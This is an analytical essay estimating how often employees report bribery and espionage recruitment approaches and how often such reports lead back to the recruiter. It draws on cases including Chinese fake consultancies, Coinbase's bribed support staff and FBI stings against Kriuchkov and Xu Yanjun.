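The Balkan survey also includes people's reasons, which the experiments lack. Most of those who kept quiet said that nobody would care, or that bribery was so common that reporting it was pointless. So the reporting rate depends partly on the recognition rate, or at least on what employees believe it to be. The previous section multiplied the two rates as if they were independent, but a security office that dismisses genuine reports will probably receive fewer of them the following year.

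### Why some people report and others stay silent

Much of the variation in these rates probably comes from how obviously wrong the request looks. Employees at an industrial company, interviewed for *When technology is not enough* (2025), typically used the reporting button when they were confident that an email was phishing, but some asked the IT department for advice when they were unsure. Most people are far less sure about a fake consultancy offer. According to *MORPHEUS*, employees who are used to email from outside the organisation are also less likely to find it suspicious. In many companies, these are the sales and purchasing staff. The reporting rate for disguised approaches is therefore likely to be low.

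A legal duty to report should help once people recognise an approach. Cleared staff don't have to decide whether a suspicious contact is worth reporting, and they know which officer to tell. They could also lose their clearance if they hide a contact that later comes to light. But a duty can discourage late reports. An employee who chats with a friendly stranger for two months before realising what the stranger is after may have to admit to two months of contacts they should have reported to the security officer.

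Where people have no duty to report, convenience probably matters more. Everyone interviewed for *When technology is not enough* found the one-click button for reporting phishing very easy to use, but hardly any company has a similar button for reporting bribes. *MORPHEUS* lists simpler reporting options among the measures that protect organisations. It also finds that people with little experience in their jobs report phishing less often, perhaps because they do not know whom to tell or do not want to look foolish in their first months.

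Research on whistleblowing discusses reprisals at length. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed cases published by a British whistleblowing charity and found that in most of them only a handful of people, and sometimes only one, could have been the source. Reprisals can also extend beyond a single employer. More than 40 British construction firms paid for access to a secret blacklist of over 3,000 people, including whistleblowers.

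An outside recruiter rarely has that kind of power over an employee. When one does, the danger of reporting depends on how many people were approached. If the police turn up after the recruiter has asked only one engineer, that engineer is the obvious source, but if the recruiter has written to 500 people, any of them could have reported it. Soliciting widely removes one reason to keep quiet, provided the employees know that others were approached too.

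Employees may worry more about how their own employer will react. Reporting an approach raises the question of why the recruiter picked them. Employees with debts, a grievance or a relative abroad may expect an unpleasant interview, and they are the people a selective recruiter would be most likely to choose. None of the figures above measures this fear, but it gives a security office a reason to treat people who report as witnesses, and to do so visibly.

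There is little evidence on whether rewards increase reporting. The ETH Zurich researchers tested a very mild reward by telling employees when they had correctly reported a malicious email. Employees who received this feedback later reported more. However, the comparison group included people who had reported only harmless emails, who may have been less able or less eager reporters to begin with, so the true effect could be smaller. Cash is a stronger incentive, and Machiavelli expected plotters' confidants to respond to it, but it could also attract invented reports, which would make real ones harder to recognise.

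Loyalty probably affects reporting more than employees expect. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which loyalty and concern for others were the key factors in whistleblowing. Participants overestimated how much features of the organisation would matter. Loyalty to an employer can hold a whistleblower back, but it gives an insider a reason to report a recruiter. Fischer and Gollwitzer summarise a 2005 review whose findings are consistent with this. People were more likely to report wrongdoing if they were satisfied with their jobs, performed well and had tenure, and if the wrongdoing was serious. Each of the review's results rests on at most six studies, and some on only two.

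If satisfied employees report more, the reporting rate depends on whom the recruiter approaches. DiMaggio told SC Media that criminals look for disgruntled staff. Such staff will tend to report less than their colleagues, so a recruiter who writes to the whole company, including its loyal majority, faces a higher rate. This supports the old argument, because broad solicitation then involves both more approaches and a greater risk per approach. It also means that an average over the whole staff is the right figure for a mass campaign but too high for one aimed at disgruntled employees.

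Colleagues' behaviour also affects the rate of reporting. WFDD's *Why do whistle blowers become whistle blowers* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Mayer put volunteers in a group that broke the rules while competing for a cash prize. Two-thirds of the volunteers later told the researcher about it when the others in the group objected, compared with one-third when the others were pleased. In an experiment in Palermo, students were more likely to refuse the experimenter when two others in the room were refusing. *On the dynamics of disobedience* does not list simply hearing that the previous student had refused among the things that made a difference. If that carries over to offices, a notice saying that other employees have turned down an offer may have less effect than one nearby colleague saying so. But the Palermo experiment measured refusal and stopped as soon as a student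 refused, so it gives no rate of reporting.

### A range for two kinds of workplace

For ordinary commercial staff who receive an openly illicit offer, a reporting rate between 2% and 20% is defensible, and 5% is a reasonable single guess. The bottom of the range is near the 1.5% from the Balkans and the 3% or so for real phishing. The top is near the rates for recently trained staff in Verizon's data and for frequent computer users at the ETH Zurich company. The 5% guess is the base reporting rate for phishing. A bribe is easier to recognise than a phishing email but harder to report, and the guess assumes that these differences roughly cancel out.

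For cleared defence staff, 10% to 50% seems plausible. They have a duty to report, regular reminders of it and a named person to tell, so their rate should be at least twice the guess for commercial staff. Rates much above 50% seem unlikely, because only 39% of the students who refused to go along with the experimenter used a complaint form that was already in the room. Higher rates are possible in a supportive group, as Mayer's two-thirds shows, but those volunteers only had to answer a researcher afterwards.

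The table applies the previous section's formulas to these ranges, assuming that employees decide independently and that 1% of approaches are accepted.

| Setting | Reporting rate | Approaches needed for at least an even chance of a report | Average recruits before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial staff | 2% to 20% | 35 down to 4 | 0.5 down to 0.05 |
| Cleared defence staff | 10% to 50% | 7 down to 1 | 0.1 down to 0.02 |

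The basis for both ranges is weak. The commercial range comes from data on phishing, student experiments and bribes that citizens paid, none of which involves offering an employee money for access. The range for cleared staff is weaker still, because it is based on the same commercial evidence, adjusted upwards by judgement, and not on any measurement of cleared staff. Neither range covers disguised approaches, for which a reporting rate well below 1% would not be surprising. Both ranges describe averages, so a particular office could easily fall outside them.

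Even so, an open offer to 500 employees of one company would very probably produce a report, including at the lowest rate in the commercial range, unless nobody at that company reports anything. For an open offer to five commercial employees, the chance of a report would be between 10% and 67%.

An organisation that wants a better figure could measure its own reporting rate by making fake offers to employees, much as it already tests them with fake phishing emails. One respondent to the Hitachi ID survey, a director at a financial company with more than 10,000 employees, said that the company had begun to "send false requests in critical areas" when it had reports of disgruntled or poorly performing staff. To estimate the rate for the whole company, it would need to test a random sample rather than only people already under suspicion. If a company made a fake offer to 300 randomly chosen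 employees and 15 reported it, the rate would be 5%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 8%. However, employees who find out that their employer tried to tempt them may be less inclined to trust the security office when a real offer comes.

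## Whether reports lead back to the recruiter

A report can stop a recruiter only after five steps. Someone who can use the report has to receive it and judge that the approach was real. Someone then has to link it to other reports of the same campaign. Investigators have to work out who is behind the campaign (attribution), and the employer or the authorities have to act. The recognition rate, c, covers only receipt and judgement. Linking takes defenders to the second level of exposure, attribution to the third, and successful action to the fourth.

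Even if each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of reports would get through all of them. The 80% is invented, because nobody seems to publish success rates for linking or attribution. The evidence on receipt and judgement is better, though most of it comes from one American agency.

### Receiving and judging reports

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the successor to the Defense Security Service, oversees companies that do classified work for the US government. In fiscal 2024, about 13,000 facilities had to report suspicious contacts to it. The agency received more than 32,000 reports, or about two and a half per facility. It identified more than 2,700 incidents in which someone was probably trying to obtain protected information or technology, or about one for every twelve reports.

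This ratio is the share of all reports that turned out to matter, whereas the recognition rate, c, is the share of reports describing real approaches that the agency recognised. Suppose the agency recognised 2,700 such reports among the 32,000 it received. Then c would be 90% if 3,000 of the reports described real approaches, but only 27% if 10,000 did. To find out which is closer, the agency would have to know how many of the reports it set aside described real approaches.

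The ratio also depends on what officials count. In ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025), the agency's director put the number of serious reports at 3,000 to 4,000. Another official, quoted in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, said that 30,000 contacts a year yielded 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity. On these counts, 8% to 17% of reports are serious or credible.

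The figures are even less informative about the reporting rate, since DCSA has acknowledged that it cannot estimate how many suspicious contacts went unreported. Some of the contacts reported to it are not approaches to insiders, because it also tracks cyberattacks and interference with supply chains.

Some reports never reach DCSA because of weaknesses at the companies. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit of DCSA by Congress's investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 1,032 security weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed in September 2025. Of these, 137 concerned reporting requirements, which include telling DCSA about suspicious contacts. In half of the 12 focus groups that the auditors held with DCSA's regional staff, participants said that many companies ran their insider threat programmes badly. One participant had asked a five-person firm about its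 programme and was told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it".

That answer has some merit, because five people who work side by side may well notice when one of them starts behaving oddly. But it doesn't tell an employee who has received a strange offer where to report it, even though these companies are legally required to have a programme. In its June 2026 announcement *Professional networking sites and online job platforms*, Canada's security service, CSIS, told people who had received suspicious offers to contact their organisation's corporate security office, but an academic or a freelance writer may not have one.

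The person who judges a report knows that most reports come to nothing. Eleven out of twelve reports to DCSA appear to be false alarms. Outside the defence industry the proportion may be much higher, at least for online contacts. The UK government announcement that gave MI5's count of about 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies also said that LinkedIn stopped 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021. In a survey of 1,000 British professionals for the same announcement, three-quarters said they had knowingly received link requests from suspicious profiles, but 53% could not name a state that posts fake ones. A security office that asked staff to report every suspicious profile would therefore receive many reports about fraudsters and very few about spies.

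DCSA's workload looks more manageable by comparison. The agency had 293 industrial security staff in the field in fiscal 2024, so each would have handled about two reports a week if the 32,000 had been divided equally. But these staff also inspect companies, and GAO found that the agency was carrying out less than 40% of its required inspections.

An organisation could measure its own recognition rate with the fake offers described in the previous section. If 15 employees reported a fake offer and the security office treated nine of those reports as genuine, the estimate of c would be 60%. With so few reports, the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The test works only if the people who handle the reports do not know about it in advance.

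### Linking separate reports

Linking reports to the same recruiter is much easier when they all arrive in one place. Suppose a recruiter approaches 500 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If all 500 work for one company, its security office is almost certain to receive at least two reports that it can compare. If they work for 100 companies, five at each, the chance that any company receives at least two reports is only about 32%. The campaign produces ten reports on average in both cases, but in the second, most companies that receive a report have no other report to compare it with.

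In principle, the American duty to pass reports upwards solves this problem. All ten reports would reach DCSA, which would be in as good a position as the single company, though it would still need to notice that they were connected.

GAO's audit gives reasons to doubt that reports would reliably lead back to the recruiter. The agency's main computer system for overseeing companies cannot identify trends over time, so staff have to export the data and look for patterns by other means. For some searches, they have to go through records one at a time. The system often fails to notify officials of messages, and counterintelligence staff cannot move its data to classified systems, where they could presumably compare it with intelligence from other sources. Headquarters sends regional staff a spreadsheet-like summary every two weeks, but one regional staff member described it as "about 50 columns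 of gobbledygook".

The auditors studied how DCSA oversees security at companies and did not specifically test how it handles reports of suspicious contacts. But the field staff who struggle with this system also receive those reports from the companies. The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendation to give regional staff better analytic tools, and in August 2026 it supplied a plan to do so by December. The last part of a replacement system is due in fiscal 2028.

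DCSA analyses suspicious contacts nationally. Its 2023 report on threats to contractors attributed nearly two-thirds of them to the Near East and the East Asia and Pacific region. This analysis helps companies know what to expect, but it sorts reports by region and technology, and two reports from the same region may describe different recruiters. Linking reports to the same recruiter requires details that recur across them, such as a phrase, a payment account or a web server.

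Outsiders sometimes find those details without any reports from employees. In early 2025, when the US government was laying off large numbers of staff, analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, investigated consulting firms that were advertising for former federal employees. The firms appeared to be separate companies based outside China, but some shared a server or had overlapping websites (The Japan Times, 2025). FDD (2025) concluded from the technical evidence that a single entity had created the whole network.

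One of the network's adverts appeared on 6 February, and newspapers were describing the network by 26 March. A similar group of fake consultancies took far longer to find. The analysts came across it while studying the first network, and FDD (2025) described it in September as a likely Chinese intelligence operation that had begun more than three years earlier. One of the group's firms had posted a new advert in mid-May, weeks after the press covered the first network.

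These discoveries support only part of the old argument. A recruiter who advertises widely leaves traces that anyone can examine, so broad solicitation can be exposed even if every employee keeps quiet. But the discoveries are not evidence that refusals lead to exposure, because the recruiters' websites exposed these networks.

### Identifying the recruiter

An employee who turns down an online approach usually knows little about the person who made it. The employee may have a profile, a company name, some messages and perhaps a phone number. If the profile is false, a second employee's report of it adds hardly anything to what investigators know about the recruiter's identity.

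The probability model treats every approach as an independent chance of exposure. That is reasonable for whether a report is received and believed, because one security officer may believe a report that another would dismiss. It is much less reasonable for whether the report leads back to the recruiter, because a false identity that misleads one employee will probably mislead the others too.

Suppose that only one campaign in five leaves a trail that investigators could follow. Even if a single recognised report is enough to start them on that trail, the chance of identifying the recruiter after n approaches is

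0.2 × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

With an exposure rate, q, of 1%, this chance is 13% after 100 approaches, 20% after 500, and still 20% after 5,000. The chance that defenders learn of at least one approach rises towards certainty as the recruiter asks more people, but the chance that they learn who the recruiter is may level off far below that.

The limit need not stay at 20%, because a recruiter who holds more conversations has more chances to make a mistake. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), gives an example. After ICIJ published an investigation into how China pursues its critics abroad, two supposed consultancies offered its reporters work. One sender, using the name William Harrison, claimed to represent a Singapore firm. When the conversation moved to WhatsApp, Harrison's contact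 details showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different, Chinese name.

The other consultancy sent a link that resembled ones used earlier by Chinese state-backed hackers. The journalists recognized the resemblance because they had already worked with Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats, to investigate a hacking campaign that targeted them. An employee who received the same link would have had nothing to compare it with. The journalists also learned Harrison's other name only because the conversation continued, and somebody who deleted the first message would not have learned it. So the reports with the best clues may come from people who nearly accepted or were slow to become suspicious.

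These people also have the most to admit. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, warns that by the time candidates for bogus consultancy jobs realise what is happening, they have often shared information they otherwise would not have.

### Chinese recruiters on networking sites

The longest public record of broad solicitation concerns Chinese intelligence services' use of professional networking sites. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs study *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media* treats recruitment on LinkedIn as a massive scaling up of older espionage practices, so this recruitment is a fair test of what happens to a recruiter who stops being selective.

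MI5 announced in May 2022 that it had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies, but it did not name China. In October 2023 its head, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in Britain, a campaign "on a pretty epic scale", according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*.

The two figures do not show how fast the activity grew. The 2022 announcement refers to more than 10,000 British targets "in the last year", while the New Statesman (2026) describes the 20,000 as a total for two and a half years, double the number in the previous period. Taken literally, this means the yearly number both fell from 10,000 to 8,000 and doubled, so at least one of the periods is probably wrong. MI5 has also not explained in these announcements how it counts approaches. The numbers are evidence that people report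 approaches only if they come largely from those reports, rather than from intelligence or the networking sites.

By 2023 the defenders knew about the campaign and believed they knew which state was running it. It was still going on in November 2025, when MI5 sent Parliament an alert naming two LinkedIn profiles, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* describes such alerts as one of the main tools for undermining spies' ability to operate. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* reported that the alert also mentioned other similar profiles, and that the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as "pure fabrication".

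It is not clear whom the alert exposed. In its announcement, the government described the profiles as belonging to headhunters who worked for Chinese intelligence officials and whom it believed to be legitimate. But according to the alert, as quoted by Firstpost, officers use false personas, and the New Statesman could not establish whether the photographs on the profiles were real. Both profiles have since disappeared. Two people may have lost their business if the headhunters were real, but if the profiles were invented, an intelligence officer may have lost only some contacts and the time spent building them up.

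Most of the people approached seem to have done nothing. *Chinese spies targeted ‘thousands’ in Westminster operation*, a news article that an anonymous user reposted online, quotes an official source as saying that the recruiters sent thousands of approaches and that people dismissed some as spam. Two recipients, a former government adviser and a member of an MP's staff, ignored the messages. The article also describes the two profiles as the most prolific in a wider group that was still operating. An unsourced repost is weak evidence, but one would expect people to ignore a disguised approach, since they would see an unwanted job offer as a nuisance rather than a security incident.

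Both of those messages became public after the alert. This suggests that a warning can prevent future recruitment and also prompt people to report old approaches, because they search their inboxes for the names. A recruiter who has approached thousands of people under one name is especially vulnerable to this. The model in the earlier sections leaves this out because it assumes that people who don't report an approach at first never will.

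On 3 June 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued their first joint bulletin of this kind. It describes how intelligence officers or their associates pose as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for analysts in defence and foreign policy. They rank the applicants by likely access to sensitive information, ask for a trial report on a harmless topic, and then say the client needs more privileged information. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, which carries the full text, attributes this activity to China's military intelligence services.

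The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports thousands of adverts. It also reports that recruiters used to contact targets directly but now increasingly wait for them to answer an advert. Years of warnings about unsolicited messages may have pushed recruiters to change, in which case exposure did hinder them. But adverts also save them the work of finding suitable people, so they might have changed anyway.

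The five services say their investigations have led to criminal prosecutions, job losses and the loss of security clearances for people who supplied information. The services mention no penalty for any officer who recruited these people.

### Thirteen websites and no announced arrests

On 10 June 2026, a week after the bulletin, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 internet domains used by one set of recruiters. Most of the domains belonged to fake consulting companies. According to the affidavit behind the seizures, the scheme had been running since November 2023. The recruiters used invented personas, stolen identities, AI-generated photographs and cryptocurrency payments, and advertised on several job sites for current and former government and military employees.

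The scheme had 31 months to work, and it found recruits. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, the fake companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. The Justice Department did not say how many people applied, how many refused or reported the offers, or how the investigation began. One or more applicants may have gone to the FBI, or investigators may equally have found the websites the way FDD's analysts found theirs.

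The US Attorney for the District of Columbia said that the scheme had been "stopped in its tracks", but this is clearly true only of the websites, which now display an FBI notice. The announcement mentions no arrests and describes the operators only as suspected Chinese agents. The operators have denied that any foreign government was involved. Anyone who still has the money and the list of applicants could register another domain. On the four-level scale, the defenders had identified the campaign and a probable sponsor, but had stopped only its means of operating.

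The seizure was still useful. Former applicants who return to one of the sites now find out whom they may have been writing to, and some may contact the FBI, which asked for information. A company whose employees were in touch with one of the firms also has 13 names to search for in its records.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Criminals have less protection than a state service, but they can also bribe several insiders before anyone stops them. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed to the US securities regulator that someone had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy customer data. The data concerned fewer than 1% of the customers who made a transaction each month. The thieves wanted to use it to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money.

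Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of these workers in the preceding months looking at data they had no business reason to see. The company dismissed them and warned the affected customers. On 11 May, it received an email demanding money in return for not publishing the data. Coinbase concluded only after this email that the earlier cases belonged to a single campaign.

So Coinbase had identified several bribed insiders individually, but it learned from the criminals that the cases were connected. It refused to pay the $20 million they demanded and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It estimated that the affair would cost between $180 million and $400 million. In December 2025 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent, again an insider rather than the recruiter.

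Nobody outside the campaign knows how many support workers refused, or whether any of them told a supervisor. Still, the outcome would be unlikely at the rates in the earlier section's first example. If 1% of people accept and 5% report, a recruiter has only about a 0.5% chance of gaining three insiders before the first report. Support workers on modest pay may accept bribes more often than in that example, or report them less often. Somebody may have reported an offer to a manager who did nothing useful with it. The result may also reflect luck and selection. If criminals tried the same thing at 200 companies and had a 0.5% chance at each, they would succeed at one on average, and the public would hear about that one.

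The last explanation is a reason not to infer acceptance rates from famous cases. Even if few insiders accept, a company whose insider does is still harmed, and a recruiter who can try 200 companies does not need good odds at any one of them.

### When the offer is a public notice

Some criminals advertise for insiders instead of contacting them individually. In 2021 the ransomware gang LockBit began displaying an offer on the screens of computers it had just attacked, promising millions of dollars to insiders who could provide access to company networks. In March 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ asked on its Telegram channel for employees of telecoms, software and call-centre companies who would sell access.

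Such notices are hard to fit into the argument. A notice that 1,000 insiders read could count as 1,000 approaches, but the reporting rate would then be close to zero because readers would have little to report. A reader who ignores the notice has no private conversation to describe, and the security office can read the notice itself and probably already knows what it says.

A low reporting rate therefore means something different here than it does for private offers. The recruiter reveals the campaign's existence from the start, so the first two levels of exposure require no report. Only the recruiter's identity and the names of the people who reply remain secret, and almost none of the readers who refuse can reveal either.

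The argument becomes relevant again once somebody answers, because the recruiter is then dealing with one person. People who answer an invitation to sell access are probably much more likely than the average employee to accept and much less likely to report it, which raises the ratio of acceptances to reports. But the recruiter cannot choose who answers, and an investigator can reply as easily as a real employee. Security researchers once answered a ransomware mailing under the name of a fictitious employee.

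Like these notices, the job adverts in the Five Eyes bulletin rely on the target to make the first move. But the adverts' purpose is hidden, so people who would never reply to a criminal do reply to them. Some of them will refuse later, when the requests become improper, and by then they will have a lot to report. A company can therefore expect more usable reports from employees who answered a false job advert than from those who only read a gang's notice, provided the applicants are willing to admit having applied.

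### How much exposure has cost recruiters

The public record of these campaigns shows a fairly consistent pattern.

| Campaign | What brought it to light | What defenders achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches on networking sites in Britain | MI5 warnings; the basis of its counts is not public | Named the state responsible and two profiles, while approaches continued |
| Fake consultancies studied by FDD | Analysts' searches of adverts and servers | Linked the firms and named a likely sponsor |
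| The 13 seized domains | Not public | Shut the websites; announced no arrests |
| Bribery at Coinbase | Company monitoring, then a demand for money | Dismissed the bribed workers; police arrested a former agent |
| LockBit's notices | The notices themselves | Disrupted the gang and named its alleged leader |

Defenders have usually reached the second level, knowledge of the campaign, though it sometimes took years. They have often partly reached the third by naming a state or a gang, but have seldom reached the fourth. In none of these five cases is there public evidence that an employee who refused an approach prompted the exposure. Refusers may have played a part that investigators prefer not to discuss, but that possibility is not enough to support premise 3. For broad campaigns, there is little evidence that reports can be traced to a recruiter. Arrests made with the help of a cooperating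 employee are better evidence for the premise, but they tend to involve a recruiter who has put much effort into one person.

What happens after a recruiter is identified depends largely on whether the police can arrest him. LockBit and Lapsus$ both advertised publicly for insiders. In February 2024 British, American and other police forces took over LockBit's website, and in May they named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so naming him did not lead to a trial. Members of Lapsus$ lived where British police could arrest them, and in August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacking.

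State protection has a similar effect. An officer who recruits over the internet from China doesn't have to fear a British prison, and the Chinese government denies that the activity exists. Even when a suspect is within reach, the authorities may be unable to act. Chatham House's *China spy case shows the UK must do more* (2025) calls prosecution a last resort in espionage cases, because the standard for conviction is high and the evidence often comes from secret sources that a trial would reveal. It adds that the damage has already happened by the time there is enough evidence to bring a case.

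Disposable identities reduce the recruiter's losses in another way, because a recruiter can replace a profile or website that defenders expose. However, the Five Eyes bulletin lists a company's short history and thin online presence among the warning signs, and a replacement company starts with both. The more often defenders force recruiters to start again, the more of their false companies will look new. A targeted company's staff can easily check for this, but they cannot trace a payment through three countries.

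All three factors weaken premise 4, that exposure harms the recruiter more than the extra recruits help. But exposure can still harm a recruiter who remains free and anonymous, by making the recruits useless, as in the earlier calculations. The prosecutions and cancelled clearances that the Five Eyes services describe, and the dismissals at Coinbase, all take insiders away from the recruiter.

There is little sign, however, that defenders find most recruits soon after the first report. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) reports that US espionage indictments rose noticeably in 2025, but that many of the offences had begun in 2024 and some as early as 2022. In each of the three previous years, only one or two similar cases had become public. Nextgov/FCW suggests that either foreign espionage surged or the government became more aggressive, and the number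 of indictments is consistent with both. Either way, a recruit who works for two years before being caught may have supplied most of what the recruiter wanted. Coinbase dismissed its insiders sooner, but the copied data had already left the company.

This record leaves out campaigns that companies stop quickly and campaigns that recruit people without ever being discovered. A security office that receives three reports in a morning, blocks the sender and warns the staff by lunchtime has defeated a broad campaign, but will probably never mention it in public. Suppose there were ten campaigns. Companies quietly stopped six in the first week, investigators found two after several years, and nobody ever found the other two. The public would know only about the two that investigators found, both of which lasted for years, and might conclude that reporting hardly ever works. The public would see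 the same two cases if companies had stopped only two early and nobody had found six.

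## Stings run with the help of the person approached

An employee who reports an approach may not yet have given the recruiter a final answer. Investigators can then run a sting, asking the employee to keep talking so that they can identify the recruiter, gather evidence or make an arrest. The recruiter thinks the conversation is promising and puts more effort into it, while the defenders learn more from each message. Unlike an employee whom defenders plant in advance, this person was a genuine target.

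Three American cases show how such operations work. Two began when the person approached reported the contact. The third, against a Chinese intelligence officer, did not, although some accounts suggest it did.

### An offer to a Tesla employee

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to a Tesla employee in Nevada whom he had met four years earlier. He then travelled to Nevada and spent the first days of August taking the employee and two of the employee's friends on outings, mostly at his own expense. According to the FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), he told the employee in a bar on 3 August that a "group" would pay him $500,000 to put malware into Tesla's network. The group would then copy the company's data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid a ransom. Kriuchkov asked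 the employee to think it over and tell nobody.

The employee told Tesla's security office, and the company promptly contacted the FBI. On 7 August, four days after the offer, agents watched and recorded the next meeting. According to the affidavit, the employee acted out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company, and never asked for payment. That fits the research in which loyalty was a key factor in reporting.

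At the recorded meeting, the employee said he would need $1 million, including $50,000 in advance. The $1 million cited in most accounts of the case was therefore his figure, twice the offer he had reported. The haggling also gave Kriuchkov a reason to keep coming back. The FBI monitored four more meetings, on 17, 18, 19 and 21 August.

At these meetings, Kriuchkov said the group hoped to get $4 million from Tesla. He said he had taken part in two earlier "projects" and that one victim had paid $4 million after a demand for $6 million. He named other companies the group had attacked and said an insider at each had installed the malware. The insider in the oldest case, three and a half years earlier, supposedly still worked at the company.

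He was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so he had reason to exaggerate. But before he put an accomplice on the phone, he asked the employee not to mention that he had talked about the other victims, which suggests that the group considered this a secret. The affidavit does not record whether the FBI confirmed any of his claims. If they were true, one employee's report gave investigators leads to insiders at several other companies.

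On 21 August Kriuchkov said the project would have to wait because the group was busy with another one. The authorities arrested him in Los Angeles within days. He pleaded guilty in March 2021, when the Associated Press reported that he could expect no more than ten months in prison. His sentence amounted to time already served, followed by deportation.

The complaint refers to his accomplices as "unknown coconspirators", and the affidavit gives little more than a nickname, a first name and the name on a phone contact. On the four-level scale, the FBI had identified and stopped the man who made the approach, but these papers give no sign that it stopped the group.

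### Who raised the alarm about Xu Yanjun

Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security who was responsible for obtaining foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu*, the appeals court's opinion (Davis, 2024), describes his methods over five years of invitations to foreign experts to give paid talks in China. In March 2017, an official at a university in Nanjing used LinkedIn to invite an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, to give one of these talks. The engineer copied five company training files onto his own computer, gave the talk, accepted $3,500 and met Xu, who was using a false name.

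The appeals court found that the engineer never told GE about the invitation. When GE's security staff and the FBI questioned him that November, he at first said that he had only visited friends and family, according to The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China's Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023). A law firm's summary, Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup*, wrongly describes the case as one of an insider reporting a recruiter, in which the engineer told his employer and the employer then called in the FBI.

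It is less clear whether GE or the FBI noticed first. *People in intelligence like us*, a report from the trial by the Cincinnati broadcaster WCPO, credits GE with spotting suspicious activity and alerting the FBI. But WCPO's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021) reports that GE's vice president of cyber security later testified that the FBI had alerted the company. The testimony is the better evidence, because he gave it under oath and it denied his own company the credit. The FBI declined to tell The New York Times how it had learned of the trip.

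This sting began after investigators caught an insider who had gone along with the recruiter, at least part of the way. After nearly eight hours of questioning, he agreed to help in return for a promise that prosecutors would not charge him. The case shows that people who seemed to have said yes can expose a recruiter, but it is not evidence that people who refuse do so.

The FBI's case agent, Bradley Hull, described the operation in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026). The engineer followed a long script in English and Mandarin that branched depending on Xu's replies. Investigators had learned that Xu disliked his boss, so they invented a difficult boss for the engineer, which also explained why the engineer could not travel to China. GE approved everything he sent. The bait included a made-up file directory and a two-page company document marked with a warning about proprietary information.

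Investigators identified Xu without meeting him. They obtained warrants for the email addresses he had used with the engineer and found that each was also the login for an iPhone backed up to Apple's servers. One account's backups contained his national identity card, his career history and notes of meetings with sources. The chronology in WCPO's *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation* dates the warrant for that account to December 2017, more than three months before his arrest.

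Arresting him was harder because Xu wanted to meet in Amsterdam, while the FBI preferred Belgium, where an economic espionage law like the American one would make extradition easier. Hull recalled that Xu was furious and protested that he had permission to travel to France and the Netherlands but not to Brussels. He went anyway, and Belgian police arrested him on 1 April 2018. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. He had served about six and a half years since his arrest when President Biden granted him clemency in the 2024 prisoner exchange described in the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

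### The officer whom Ron Hansen tried to recruit

Chinese intelligence recruited Ron Rockwell Hansen, who had worked for the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in 2014. Courthouse News reports that he earned more than $800,000 over four years. From May 2016, he also asked a serving DIA officer for secrets to sell to the Chinese.

That officer reported Hansen to the DIA and became an FBI source, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage*. On 2 June 2018 the officer gave him classified documents Hansen had asked for. Hansen read them and took notes, and agents arrested him on his way to the airport for a flight to China. He received ten years in prison.

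Courthouse News treats the attempt to recruit a colleague as the mistake that gave Hansen away. The FBI probably had other evidence against him, because it also interviewed him and copied his notes when he re-entered the country (ClearanceJobs, 2019). The officer's report gave investigators access to a man who had been selling information for years, but not to the Chinese officers who paid him, and the announcement of his sentence mentions no charges against them.

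### What investigators gain by waiting

Machiavelli's plotter could answer a single accuser with a denial. Kriuchkov could have done the same after the conversation in the bar, because the FBI had only the employee's account and some friendly messages. By 21 August, the FBI had monitored five meetings, and Kriuchkov had explained the plan in his own words. The FBI had also learned his full name, whereas Tesla's first report had identified him only as "Egor".

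A sting can also expose people who never reported anything. Hull's team found about 2,000 contacts on Xu's devices, though Hull stressed that these included colleagues and industry acquaintances as well as sources. A recording on one of Xu's phones led agents to Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell, another aviation company, who pleaded guilty to exporting items without a licence. Evidence from the investigation helped prosecutors charge Ji Chaoqun, a source for the ministry who had joined the US Army.

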